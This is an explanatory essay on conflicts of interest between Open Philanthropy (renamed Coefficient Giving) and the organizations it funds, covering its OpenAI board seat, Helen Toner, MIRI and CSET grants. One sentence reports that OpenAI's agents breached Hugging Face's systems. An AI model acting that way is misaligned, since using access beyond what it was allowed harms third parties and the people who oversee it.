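# Open Philanthropy staff in the leadership of organizations it funds

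## What counts as a revolving door between a funder and its grantees

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety, meaning research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Several people have worked both for it and for organizations it funds, and some have sat on the boards of such organizations while on its staff. The best-known example is the seat on OpenAI's board that came with a $30 million grant. Commentators often call all of these ties a "revolving door", a term for people moving in either direction between an organization that has power over others and the organizations subject to that power. The term is most familiar from government, where an official who regulates banks may later take a job at one. How well it fits a funder depends on how much power the funder has over its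 grantees and which of its people hold that power.

### How the money moves

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook). It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), and Good Ventures has remained its main source of money. When it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, it said the couple had given over $4 billion with its help (Coefficient Giving 2025). Other donors had given over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and it changed its name partly to attract more of them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that these other donors' money had until then gone mostly to global health.

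The people who choose the grants do not formally work for the organizations that make them. Good Ventures had no employees in 2025 and relied on recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate grants work for Coefficient Giving LLC, a company that makes no grants itself and sends its recommendations to Good Ventures, an affiliated public charity or other funders. Tuna chairs the company's board and Moskovitz sits on it, so the main donors also oversee the people who advise them.

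A grant usually starts with one staff member, the grant investigator, who examines a possible grant and recommends for or against it. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the typical steps, though its funds vary them. The investigator finds a candidate, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, one to three months of research follow, which take about 20 hours of the candidate's time. The investigator then makes the case in a longer write-up, and managers and senior leaders decide, often within two weeks. The recommendation then goes to a payer, which runs legal checks and gives formal approval. In practice, the recommendation is the decision, since more than 99.5% of the grants approved internally have been funded, and most of the exceptions fell through at the grantee's request. After the award, the investigator commonly checks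 in with the grantee about every six months, and a renewal means a new investigation.

The investigator's say in grant decisions has changed over time. In earlier years, Open Philanthropy wanted at least 90% of a program officer's grantmaking (a program officer handles a foundation's grants in a particular field) to be of a kind that its co-founders, Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The remaining 10% needed only basic checks. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after the first conversation.

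Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post from 2026, estimated that a new AI grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post's author conceded in the comments that money from other sources is scarcer for grantees who want to diversify their funders. An AI safety group that loses Coefficient Giving's support may therefore have trouble replacing it.

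Some of these grantees also scrutinize AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood is a Coefficient Giving grantee, and the funder's staff had recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years.

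### What a director can do that an adviser cannot

Most of these organizations are nonprofits, which have no shareholders, and a board of directors has final authority. Karnofsky, who has served on several such boards, wrote in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* that a majority of directors can do anything, including firing the chief executive, dissolving the organization, and adding or removing directors. Nobody outside the board can remove a director. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Guide for Board Members of Charitable Organizations* (2022), the board's ordinary work includes hiring the chief executive, reviewing that person's work and setting their pay, and each director has a right to reasonable access to management, internal information and the auditors. Directors can't sign this responsibility away, at least in California. *What Every Nonprofit Board Member Should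 Know*, by the law firm Adler & Colvin, recounts how a court there voided a contract that gave a manager complete control of a corporation's property.

In practice boards use little of this power. They meet every few months, the staff set much of the agenda, and the votes tend to be formalities. Karnofsky nonetheless thinks the most important test of a director is whether they will get the chief executive replaced when, and only when, the mission calls for it. A seat can therefore matter little for years and then matter a great deal when the board has to make that decision. Karnofsky puts the usual size of a board at three to ten people, so a single director holds between a tenth and a third of the votes and needs allies to do anything drastic.

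An adviser has no vote and no legal duty to govern. An adviser the chief executive trusts may well have more day-to-day influence than a quiet director, but the chief executive can ignore the advice or stop asking for it. Board observers, who attend meetings and may speak but cannot vote, fall between advisers and directors.

A 2010 version of the Gates Foundation's *Board Service Policy and Guidelines* bars a program officer from both managing a grant and sitting on the grantee's board unless the foundation's chief executive approves. The officer needs only a manager's permission to sit on an advisory board if the role carries no legal duties.

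### Two loyalties

The stricter rule exists because directors have a duty of loyalty, a legal obligation to act in good faith and in what they reasonably believe to be the organization's best interest, whatever their other commitments. Under the Gates Foundation's reading of the law, a program officer who joins a grantee's board owes more loyalty to the grantee than to their employer, even if the employer arranged the seat and pays the expenses. But a grant investigator's job is to compare applicants and send the donors' money wherever it will do the most good, which may be to a different organization.

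The conflict arises in ordinary board business. A board may have to choose between a strategy that is healthier for the organization in the long run and one that is closer to what the funder wants. Or a director may learn in a board meeting that the organization is in trouble, just as the funder is considering whether to renew its grant. The funder would badly want to know, but the director generally has to keep the information confidential unless the grantee agrees to share it.

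The standard remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means staying out of the decision. In *Managing conflicts of interest in a charity* (2020), the charity regulator for England and Wales expects conflicted trustees, at a minimum, to leave the discussion, abstain from the vote and not be counted toward the quorum. This applies to "loyalty conflicts" as well as financial ones, and the guidance's examples include decisions that involve a trustee's employer or the body that appointed the trustee.

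Recusal works less well when the funder is heavily involved in the grantee's affairs. According to the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Issues Grantmakers Should Consider Before Placing a Representative on a Grantee’s Board* (2018), a representative who sits out everything beyond the foundation's own project can hardly govern the organization, and one who stays may make the other directors less candid about budgets, staff and rival funders. The worst arrangement it describes is a program officer who monitors a project for the foundation and also sits on the board with final authority over it. That officer oversees his or her own decisions, and the project's results may affect the officer's performance review. The Council on Foundations' *Pros and Cons of Sharing Board Members With Grantees* adds that following a conflict policy reduces the effect of a conflict but doesn't eliminate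 the conflict.

Such seats are not necessarily improper. A new organization may have nobody else with the relevant experience, and a funder that has provided most of its money has good reason to watch it closely. The National Center for Family Philanthropy considers a seat easier to justify at a start-up than at an established organization with an experienced board. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, but the funder allows it under certain conditions.

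### Four ties

Two of the ties that people call a revolving door involve a change of job. In the first, someone leaves a grantee to work for the funder. The worry is that they will favor old colleagues or keep seeing the field as those colleagues do. The benefit is that the funder gains someone who knows the work firsthand. In the second, someone leaves the funder to work for a grantee. The worry is that a grant investigator who hopes for a job at an organization has a reason to evaluate it less critically. After the move, another concern is that the grantee employs someone who knows how the funder makes decisions and is on friendly terms with the people who make them.

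The other two ties are board seats, which a person can hold without changing jobs. A seat tied to a grant is one that the funder obtains on the grantee's board as part of the grant arrangement. In a sample clause from the National Center for Family Philanthropy, the foundation may appoint a voting or non-voting representative for as long as the grant runs, and the grantee may remove that person only with the foundation's approval. The representative need not be a foundation employee. The Gates Foundation considered sponsoring such seats where it was a significant funder, which it defined as giving a grant of more than $20 million or more than half of an organization's funding in any year. It ruled out veto rights and a majority on any grantee's board.

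The remaining tie is a seat that serving staff hold for any other reason. The person may have joined the board before taking the job at the funder, or the organization may have wanted their expertise. The legal duties are the same as in a tied seat, but the source of the conflict differs. *Conflict of interest*, guidance from the Scottish charity regulator OSCR, distinguishes an "appointment conflict", which involves the interests of whoever appointed the trustee, from a "personal conflict", which involves the trustee's own. The two kinds of seat can be told apart when the staff member leaves the funder, because the funder has a claim only on a tied seat, for which it can put forward someone else while the grant lasts.

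Strictly speaking, only the two moves are a revolving door. A current staff member of the funder who sits on a grantee's board arguably has the more serious conflict, because that person owes duties to both organizations at once, whereas someone who changes jobs has at least given up the first set of duties before taking on the second.

### Three questions for any case

Most cases can be classified as strict or loose. A case is strict if the person worked for the funder at the time or earlier, the organization was a grantee at the time, and the role carried decision-making power. It is loose if any of these conditions is not met.

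"That time" means the date of the move, or the period in which the person held the seat. For someone who moves from a grantee to the funder, the relevant role is the new one, since a grant investigator has power over grants that an office manager lacks.

An organization is a grantee only while its grant is running. Donors' shares in a company may raise other concerns, but they do not make the company a grantee. Some funders apply their preventive rules more widely. Under the MacArthur Foundation's *Paid Work Outside Foundation*, staff should ordinarily not take paid work or paid board seats with current grantees, past grantees, or organizations reasonably likely to be considered for a grant. That is a sensible precaution, but using it to classify cases in AI safety would include too many organizations, because in a field with one dominant funder almost every organization is a likely future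 grantee.

In a hypothetical case, Ana works as a grant investigator at the funder from 2019 until March 2023. In June 2022 the funder awards a two-year grant to a small nonprofit, the Larch Institute, and in April 2023 Ana becomes Larch's executive director. This is a strict case of a move from funder to grantee because she left the funder just the month before, the grant still has more than a year to run, and as executive director she decides how to spend it. It calls for finding out whether Ana worked on the Larch grant, when she and Larch first discussed the job, and which of her former colleagues will handle the renewal.

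If Larch had received its first grant in June 2024 instead of June 2022, and everything else were the same, the case would be loose. Larch would not have been a grantee when Ana changed jobs, so the funder would have had no leverage over it, and there would have been no Larch grant for her to favor. A conflict of interest could still arise in 2024, when Ana's former colleagues assess an application from someone they know, but it would be the funder's conflict, and the funder could deal with it by disclosing the relationship or assigning the application to someone else.

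Ana's case would also fit the term only loosely if her role were different. If she had joined Larch in April 2023 as an unpaid adviser, the answer to the question about power would be no. If she had kept her job at the funder and taken a voting seat on Larch's board during the original grant, all three answers would be yes, but she would not have moved from one organization to the other. The terms of the grant would show whether the seat was tied to it.

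Someone who looks Ana up in 2026 will find that she used to work for the funder and now runs Larch, a grantee. They will find this whether the first grant came in 2022 or 2024, so a list of current jobs and grants cannot separate the strict case from the loose one. Distinguishing them requires the dates of the grants and of her employment.

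## The OpenAI board seat that came with a $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab in its second year. The grant provided $10 million a year in general support for three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, took a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Good Ventures posted the same terms on its own site.

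### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI made the first approach, asking about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy came back with the proposal for a partnership. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good on its own, but that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". In particular, it wanted a part in deciding how OpenAI approached safety and governance. (OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so it is not the place to look for the funder's harshest private doubts.)

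Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a lab outside academia and government that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit best. It expected OpenAI to matter far more than organizations that work only on reducing risk if transformative AI came within 20 years. It also found planning ten or more years ahead difficult, and thought close ties to a leading lab would help it respond to many possible futures, whereas a grant for one line of research would be useful in only a few.

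Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings, which is much more contact than most directors have. He expected to argue for more alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), for serious analysis of future policy problems and for high-quality basic research. So some of the influence Open Philanthropy hoped for didn't depend on a board vote.

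Open Philanthropy disclosed in two sentences that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates largely on its technical advisers' opinions, and it consulted its advisers again while considering the grant. It did not specify whether Amodei and Christiano were among the advisers it relied on. If they were, it relied partly on OpenAI's own employees to assess OpenAI. It also talked to other AI labs and to safety organizations. It described no recusals.

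Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It wanted to find out whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organizations' leaders agreed about the risks of AI. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing those risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. As of 2024 the grant page still described these plans but reported no findings and no renewal. The informal reviews may well have taken place in private, but people outside Open Philanthropy have had to argue about the grant without its answers to these questions.

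### Whether the seat was worth it

A defender of the grant has to believe that the board seat gave Open Philanthropy real influence, that the money did little to speed up OpenAI, and that the influence did more good than the speedup did harm. Speedup counts as a harm in this debate because faster progress leaves less time to make the technology safe.

There is little public evidence of the seat's influence on OpenAI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, someone asked how the funder had used its seat. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, replied that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that he was unsure what he could legally share and that it is hard to show what any one director has changed.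 Another participant recalled hearing that the seat had led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret, but this account is secondhand and outsiders cannot check it.

In July 2023, Remmelt (2023) asked on the forum, in *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, about the effects of this grant and of several investments in AI companies. Ryan Greenblatt answered that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made. He thought the seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and credited that influence with, for example, more emphasis on alignment, but he didn't point to a particular decision. Another commenter cited OpenAI's new promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. Will Aldred later pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, which would be a tiny fraction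 of what it would have by 2027 if growth continued. The promise is also weak evidence that the seat had an effect, because Karnofsky had left the board well over a year earlier and nobody in the discussion traced the promise to him.

The $30 million grant was large enough to matter to a lab that was paying its bills from year to year, unless OpenAI could easily have found the money elsewhere. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million. The grant provided $10 million a year, nearly a third of that total. It was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, but OpenAI could not spend pledged money until it arrived.

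After looking back at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz concluded that there was effectively no chance that OpenAI had needed the grant to start. He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm earlier than it did in 2019, or that the original funders might have put in more. A skeptic in the discussion replied that frontier research is unpredictable, and that with less money OpenAI might have run out before it had a result impressive enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. Moskovitz answered that OpenAI would have needed only about $30 million at that point, at any valuation, to keep going until it had a better model.

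This seems a good reply to the claim that the grant saved OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the grant had no effect on OpenAI's pace, since a lab that has to raise money early may raise less or spend longer raising it. An earlier for-profit arm might also have brought in large investors sooner, in which case the grant would have slowed OpenAI down. Moskovitz hoped that Open Philanthropy's participation had slowed it down. He knows more about the negotiations than his critics do, but he is also defending how his own money was spent.

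Within weeks of the grant, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman had raised a different objection in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that the seat's low price was a problem, although some people thought it was cheap at 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment. If the sum meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, it must have been getting something else in return, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. In a companion post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he worried that OpenAI would draw attention and money away from groups that worked directly on the safety of superintelligent AI.

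In the comments, Hoffman argued that the grant either materially scaled up OpenAI, which he regarded as a lab that increased the risk from AI, or, if it didn't, served as an endorsement. Several readers thought he had ignored more ordinary explanations. One replied that OpenAI had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, so it hardly needed Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Another suggested that the three years were a trial of the relationship, and that OpenAI might have had much less cash on hand than donors had pledged. Hoffman answered that he was less worried about people who already followed AI safety than about donors a year later, who would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume that experts approved of it.

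Moskovitz's account of the negotiations fits neither half of the dilemma well. He recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, would have been happy whether or not the funder joined. He added that young organizations normally give board seats to major backers and want to be on good terms with them. On this account, OpenAI gave up little by offering the seat and may have just valued the relationship. But the worry about endorsement remains, because a grant can make a lab look safer whether or not the lab wanted that effect.

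Greenblatt, who defended the grant, agreed with Hoffman that its main possible harm came from endorsing OpenAI. He thought the grant might have encouraged effective altruists to work there, and guessed that people with such motives had together brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He thought the $30 million itself had a tiny effect by comparison. But he also thought that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI without the grant. Unlike Hoffman, he thought their presence was probably good overall, because they did safety work and gained influence.

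The commenter NickLaing argued that even a 0.001% contribution to the race between AI companies could make the grant harmful. Greenblatt replied that if the grant made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, that would be "an amazingly good trade", though he thought the real speed-up was probably far larger. NickLaing's instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the same 5% gain, but he was unsure, and a good counterargument could have changed his mind. Both could be right, because the break-even point could lie anywhere between 0.001% and 0.1%. Neither commenter could measure the real speed-up or gain in focus.

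Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that, other things being equal, it is bad for AI to advance faster, but he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. This argument supports the grant only if the grant was important to OpenAI's success, which Moskovitz denies. Karnofsky's more relevant point was that much of the purpose of the grant was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that this had benefits. Since those decisions are mostly private, his judgment is hard to test.

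### How the seat passed to Helen Toner

Karnofsky stayed on the board after the three years of funding ended. OpenAI's tax filings list him as a director every year from 2017 to 2021, according to John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. He left in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, with her brother Dario. OpenAI did not announce his departure at the time.

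Karnofsky's conflict of interest may have been serious before he left the board. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Simon Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers and tried unsuccessfully to get Altman, by then the chief executive, pushed out. Karnofsky was a director at the time, and his wife and brother-in-law were among the people who went on to found Anthropic. Recusal exists for decisions like this, and how he handled it would be one of the best tests of how valuable the seat was.

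Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board on September 8, 2021. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy and was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. OpenAI's announcement mentioned her earlier job at Open Philanthropy and included praise from Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI, 2021). It did not mention Karnofsky or any right of Open Philanthropy to a seat.

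Some accounts state as fact that Karnofsky invited Toner to replace him. The evidence for this is plausible but indirect. According to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, Toner "succeeded her former manager" after he stepped down, which establishes the order of events and that they knew each other well. Loeber concluded that Karnofsky had picked her, but he based this on their shared employer and his own impression that the seat was permanent. The tax filing for 2021 doesn't help, because it lists everyone who served at any point in the year.

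Karnofsky may well have suggested Toner, since departing directors often suggest successors and the board may have welcomed another expert on AI policy. But a suggestion is much weaker than a right to appoint. The grant ran for three years from March 2017, and Karnofsky told Patel that it had bought Open Philanthropy a board seat "for a few years". A reader of Loeber's timeline argued that the deal had long since expired and Karnofsky could not have forced Toner on the board. OpenAI's directors had to agree to her appointment, and she owed her legal duties to OpenAI, so Loeber's description of her seat as "bought-and-paid-for" seems wrong.

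The classification of the tie also depends on the dates. While the grant was running, Karnofsky held a voting seat on a grantee's board as a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. He was still on Open Philanthropy's staff from 2020, but OpenAI was apparently no longer a grantee. Toner's appointment is only loosely a revolving-door case, because the grant had ended by the time she, a former Open Philanthropy employee, became a voting board member.

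### What the seat could do in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and Brockman. Toner's vote mattered so much partly because the board had shrunk. Three directors had left earlier that year, and the rest had not agreed on replacements. On the nine-member board of the previous December, four votes would have been one short of a majority.

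The day after the removal, Loeber objected that Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy. He also saw a hint of a corporate conflict in the funder's links to Anthropic, but did not accuse anyone of acting on it. Later testimony makes it harder to see the removal as the funder's doing. Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had served on its board since at least 2017, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

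Toner's position on the board was less secure than the term "funder's seat" suggests. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published a CSET paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Altman complained to her about it, and Sutskever later testified that he had at one point supported her removal. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any one of them without warning, and no grant agreement protected her.

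The board had the legal power to fire Altman but could not make the decision last. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

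Critics of the grant see Altman's return as proof that the seat brought little influence. One reply is that the outcome was in doubt for several days, and that people who now call the board powerless would have judged it differently if Altman had stayed out. This is partly right, since a seat that helps remove a chief executive even briefly is worth more than an advisory role. But the employees and investors prevailed without any votes, so a funder that buys a vote should not expect to control the outcome when staff and investors disagree with it.

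The board also depended on management for information. In her first extensive public remarks on the affair, reported by Hetzner (2024) in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. In May 2026 jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission watched her video testimony. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she told them that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, and that she was used to the board not being informed. Altman denied being dishonest in his own testimony.

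Toner lost her seat in the dispute, so she has a stake in how people see it. But if she is right about ChatGPT, a director in 2022 knew no more about the release of OpenAI's most important product than the general public did. Karnofsky had left by then, and his weekly visits may have kept him better informed than his successors were. Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by citing the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety, but directors can't do much about the safety of a product they haven't been told about.

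After Toner's departure, OpenAI filled its board with people from business, government and large nonprofits. Open Philanthropy had no right to name a replacement.

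## People who moved between Open Philanthropy and its grantees

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking for years, came from an organization that Open Philanthropy later funded. He had led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that does technical research on the risks of advanced AI, since 2011. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, told MIRI's supporters that he would start a research job on June 1 at GiveWell, which Open Philanthropy had not yet separated from. He looked forward to supporting MIRI "both financially and as a close advisor".

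Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates MIRI's first Open Philanthropy grant to August 2016, 14 months after Muehlhauser changed jobs. MIRI was not a grantee when he left, so his move is a loose case of the revolving door. His new role carried little power over grants at first. He spent his early years as a research analyst, on subjects that included animal consciousness and forecasting, and later became managing director, according to his staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*.

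Open Philanthropy had also known MIRI for years before it hired Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it recounted that Karnofsky had published a critique of MIRI in 2012, that Muehlhauser had replied, and that the two had taken part in another published discussion in 2013. Open Philanthropy said its early conversations with MIRI helped persuade it to work on AI risk.

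### The MIRI grants

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI unusually closely before the first grant. It focused on MIRI's main research program, "Agent Foundations", which dealt with highly theoretical questions about how a reliable AI system should reason. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results that MIRI submitted, though not every reviewer saw every result. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the program, and the decision-makers and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

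Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had made limited progress on a program with little potential to reduce the risks, and compared the reviewed output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, despite "strong reservations", partly because it thought its own assessment might be wrong, MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and MIRI's staff had put a lot of time into the review. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not its work was good.

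This does not look like a favor to a colleague's old employer. Open Philanthropy attributed the judgments mainly to Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, the program officer who led the investigation. Dewey had worked with MIRI, so at least one of the people who turned down the larger grant had his own tie to the organization.

In its long account of the decision, Open Philanthropy did not mention Muehlhauser, an employee who had run MIRI until the previous year. It did take precautions over another tie, asking for work by MIRI's newer staff partly because Paul Christiano, one of the advisers reviewing the papers, might have been involved in older ones. It could easily have added a sentence about Muehlhauser. He may well have had no part in the decision, but readers have to infer this from the list of people who did.

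In October 2017 the funder renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Beckstead was again the investigator. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase mainly to a very positive review by an outstanding machine learning researcher, whom it does not name. The review was of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The funder added that it had by then made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It remained skeptical of MIRI's research on balance, but now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

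A much larger grant rested heavily on one anonymous opinion, but there was new evidence to review. Logical induction had been the unpublished result among the five in 2016, and no outside academic had assessed it then because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. An honest process would produce a change of mind after an expert had read the finished work, but a biased process could too.

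It is harder to tell who decided the later grants. MIRI received $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. MIRI (2020) called the 2020 award its largest to date and expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. The investigator for both grants was a committee. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, which does not name the members, the committee consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers. Each member proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. It adopted this method partly because it felt it wasn't overseeing these grantees closely enough, given how much of their money it provided.

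Muehlhauser may or may not have been on the committee. If he was, averaging would have reduced his influence but not removed it. On a committee of five, for example, a member who proposed an extra $1 million for MIRI would have raised its grant by $200,000. Under majority voting, that member would have had no effect unless the others were closely divided.

Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers retrain for AI safety work, and it listed Claire Zabel as the grant's investigator. These five grants total about $14.8 million, and Muehlhauser was not the named investigator for any of them.

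In early 2026 MIRI received $10 million more from Moskovitz. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) credits him by name and does not mention Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's staff may have advised him privately, but he has had years to form his own opinion of MIRI. That opinion could explain support that outsiders might attribute to a former MIRI director on Coefficient Giving's staff.

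Muehlhauser could also show a subtler favoritism, toward MIRI's way of thinking rather than MIRI itself. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as lukeprog, he has written that since 2010 he has thought superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He thinks he differs from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, mainly over how confident anyone can be about this. His view is close to MIRI's, but he says he held it before he ran MIRI, so it probably led him to take the job rather than the other way around. Open Philanthropy would have hired someone with these beliefs even if he had come from a university.

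### Toner and the founding of CSET

Muehlhauser did investigate the much larger grant that launched CSET, a Georgetown think tank. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in January 2019, for $55 million over five years. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had advised officials and grantmakers on AI policy, was on CSET's founding team and became its director of strategy. Between the two jobs, she lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI.

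Open Philanthropy disclosed Toner's earlier job in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which lists her among seven team members and notes that she previously worked "here at the Open Philanthropy Project". The note is part of her credentials, alongside other team members' years at the CIA or the Department of Homeland Security. The list of risks does not include the tie, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether Toner had discussed plans for CSET with her former colleagues before they funded it.

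Her presence was probably not the main reason for the grant. The funder put far more weight on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. It had checked his reputation with people in defense, intelligence and policymaking, and warned that it would "need to reconsider" its support if he left. He did leave, but the funder continued its support, giving $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August. CSET (2025) credited Dewey Murdick with nearly five years of leadership when he stepped down in September 2025, so he was already in charge by the time of the August grant.

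A critic could argue that Open Philanthropy had made its support conditional on one person, then dropped the condition because it trusted others at CSET, including Toner. Open Philanthropy could equally have been impressed by two years of CSET's work, or reluctant to abandon a center it had created. The three grants add up to about $102 million. The last was $38.9 million, though an article about it on CSET's site put it at $42 million. The article also put CSET's total funding at over $100 million, so Open Philanthropy had evidently supplied most of the money.

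Toner's 2019 move to CSET satisfies a fairly strict reading of the three questions about employment, grants and power. She had worked for Open Philanthropy, CSET was a grantee from the start, and a director of strategy has real influence even without the final say. CSET credits her with helping to define its long-term priorities and leading a multimillion-dollar program of technical research grants, which made her a grantmaker again. Her time in Beijing weakens the case somewhat because it makes it less likely that she was considering a job at CSET while still on Open Philanthropy's payroll, though it does not rule out early conversations.

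She held the same CSET post throughout her time on OpenAI's board. She became interim executive director on September 2, 2025, was still interim in April 2026, and by August 2026 CSET listed her as executive director. The job put her in charge of about 50 people, but it was a promotion within CSET rather than another move between Open Philanthropy and a grantee. The promotion came more than six years after CSET's launch and after the three-year term of the August 2021 grant had ended, although CSET had expected its money to last through 2025.

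The announcement of her interim appointment does not identify who chose her and mentions no role for Open Philanthropy. In it, Joel Hellman, dean of the Georgetown school that CSET belongs to, praised her role in building CSET "from the ground up". CSET is also part of a university, an employer that does not depend on Open Philanthropy in the way a small nonprofit might.

### Other moves

Zach Robinson spent three years at Open Philanthropy, more than half of them as chief of staff, and later became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy had recommended $2.8 million to the Centre in 2019, followed by two grants totaling $4.1 million. It isn't clear from these grants alone whether one was still running when he took over. A chief of staff knows how the whole funder works, which could help a grantee even if he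 had never handled its grants.

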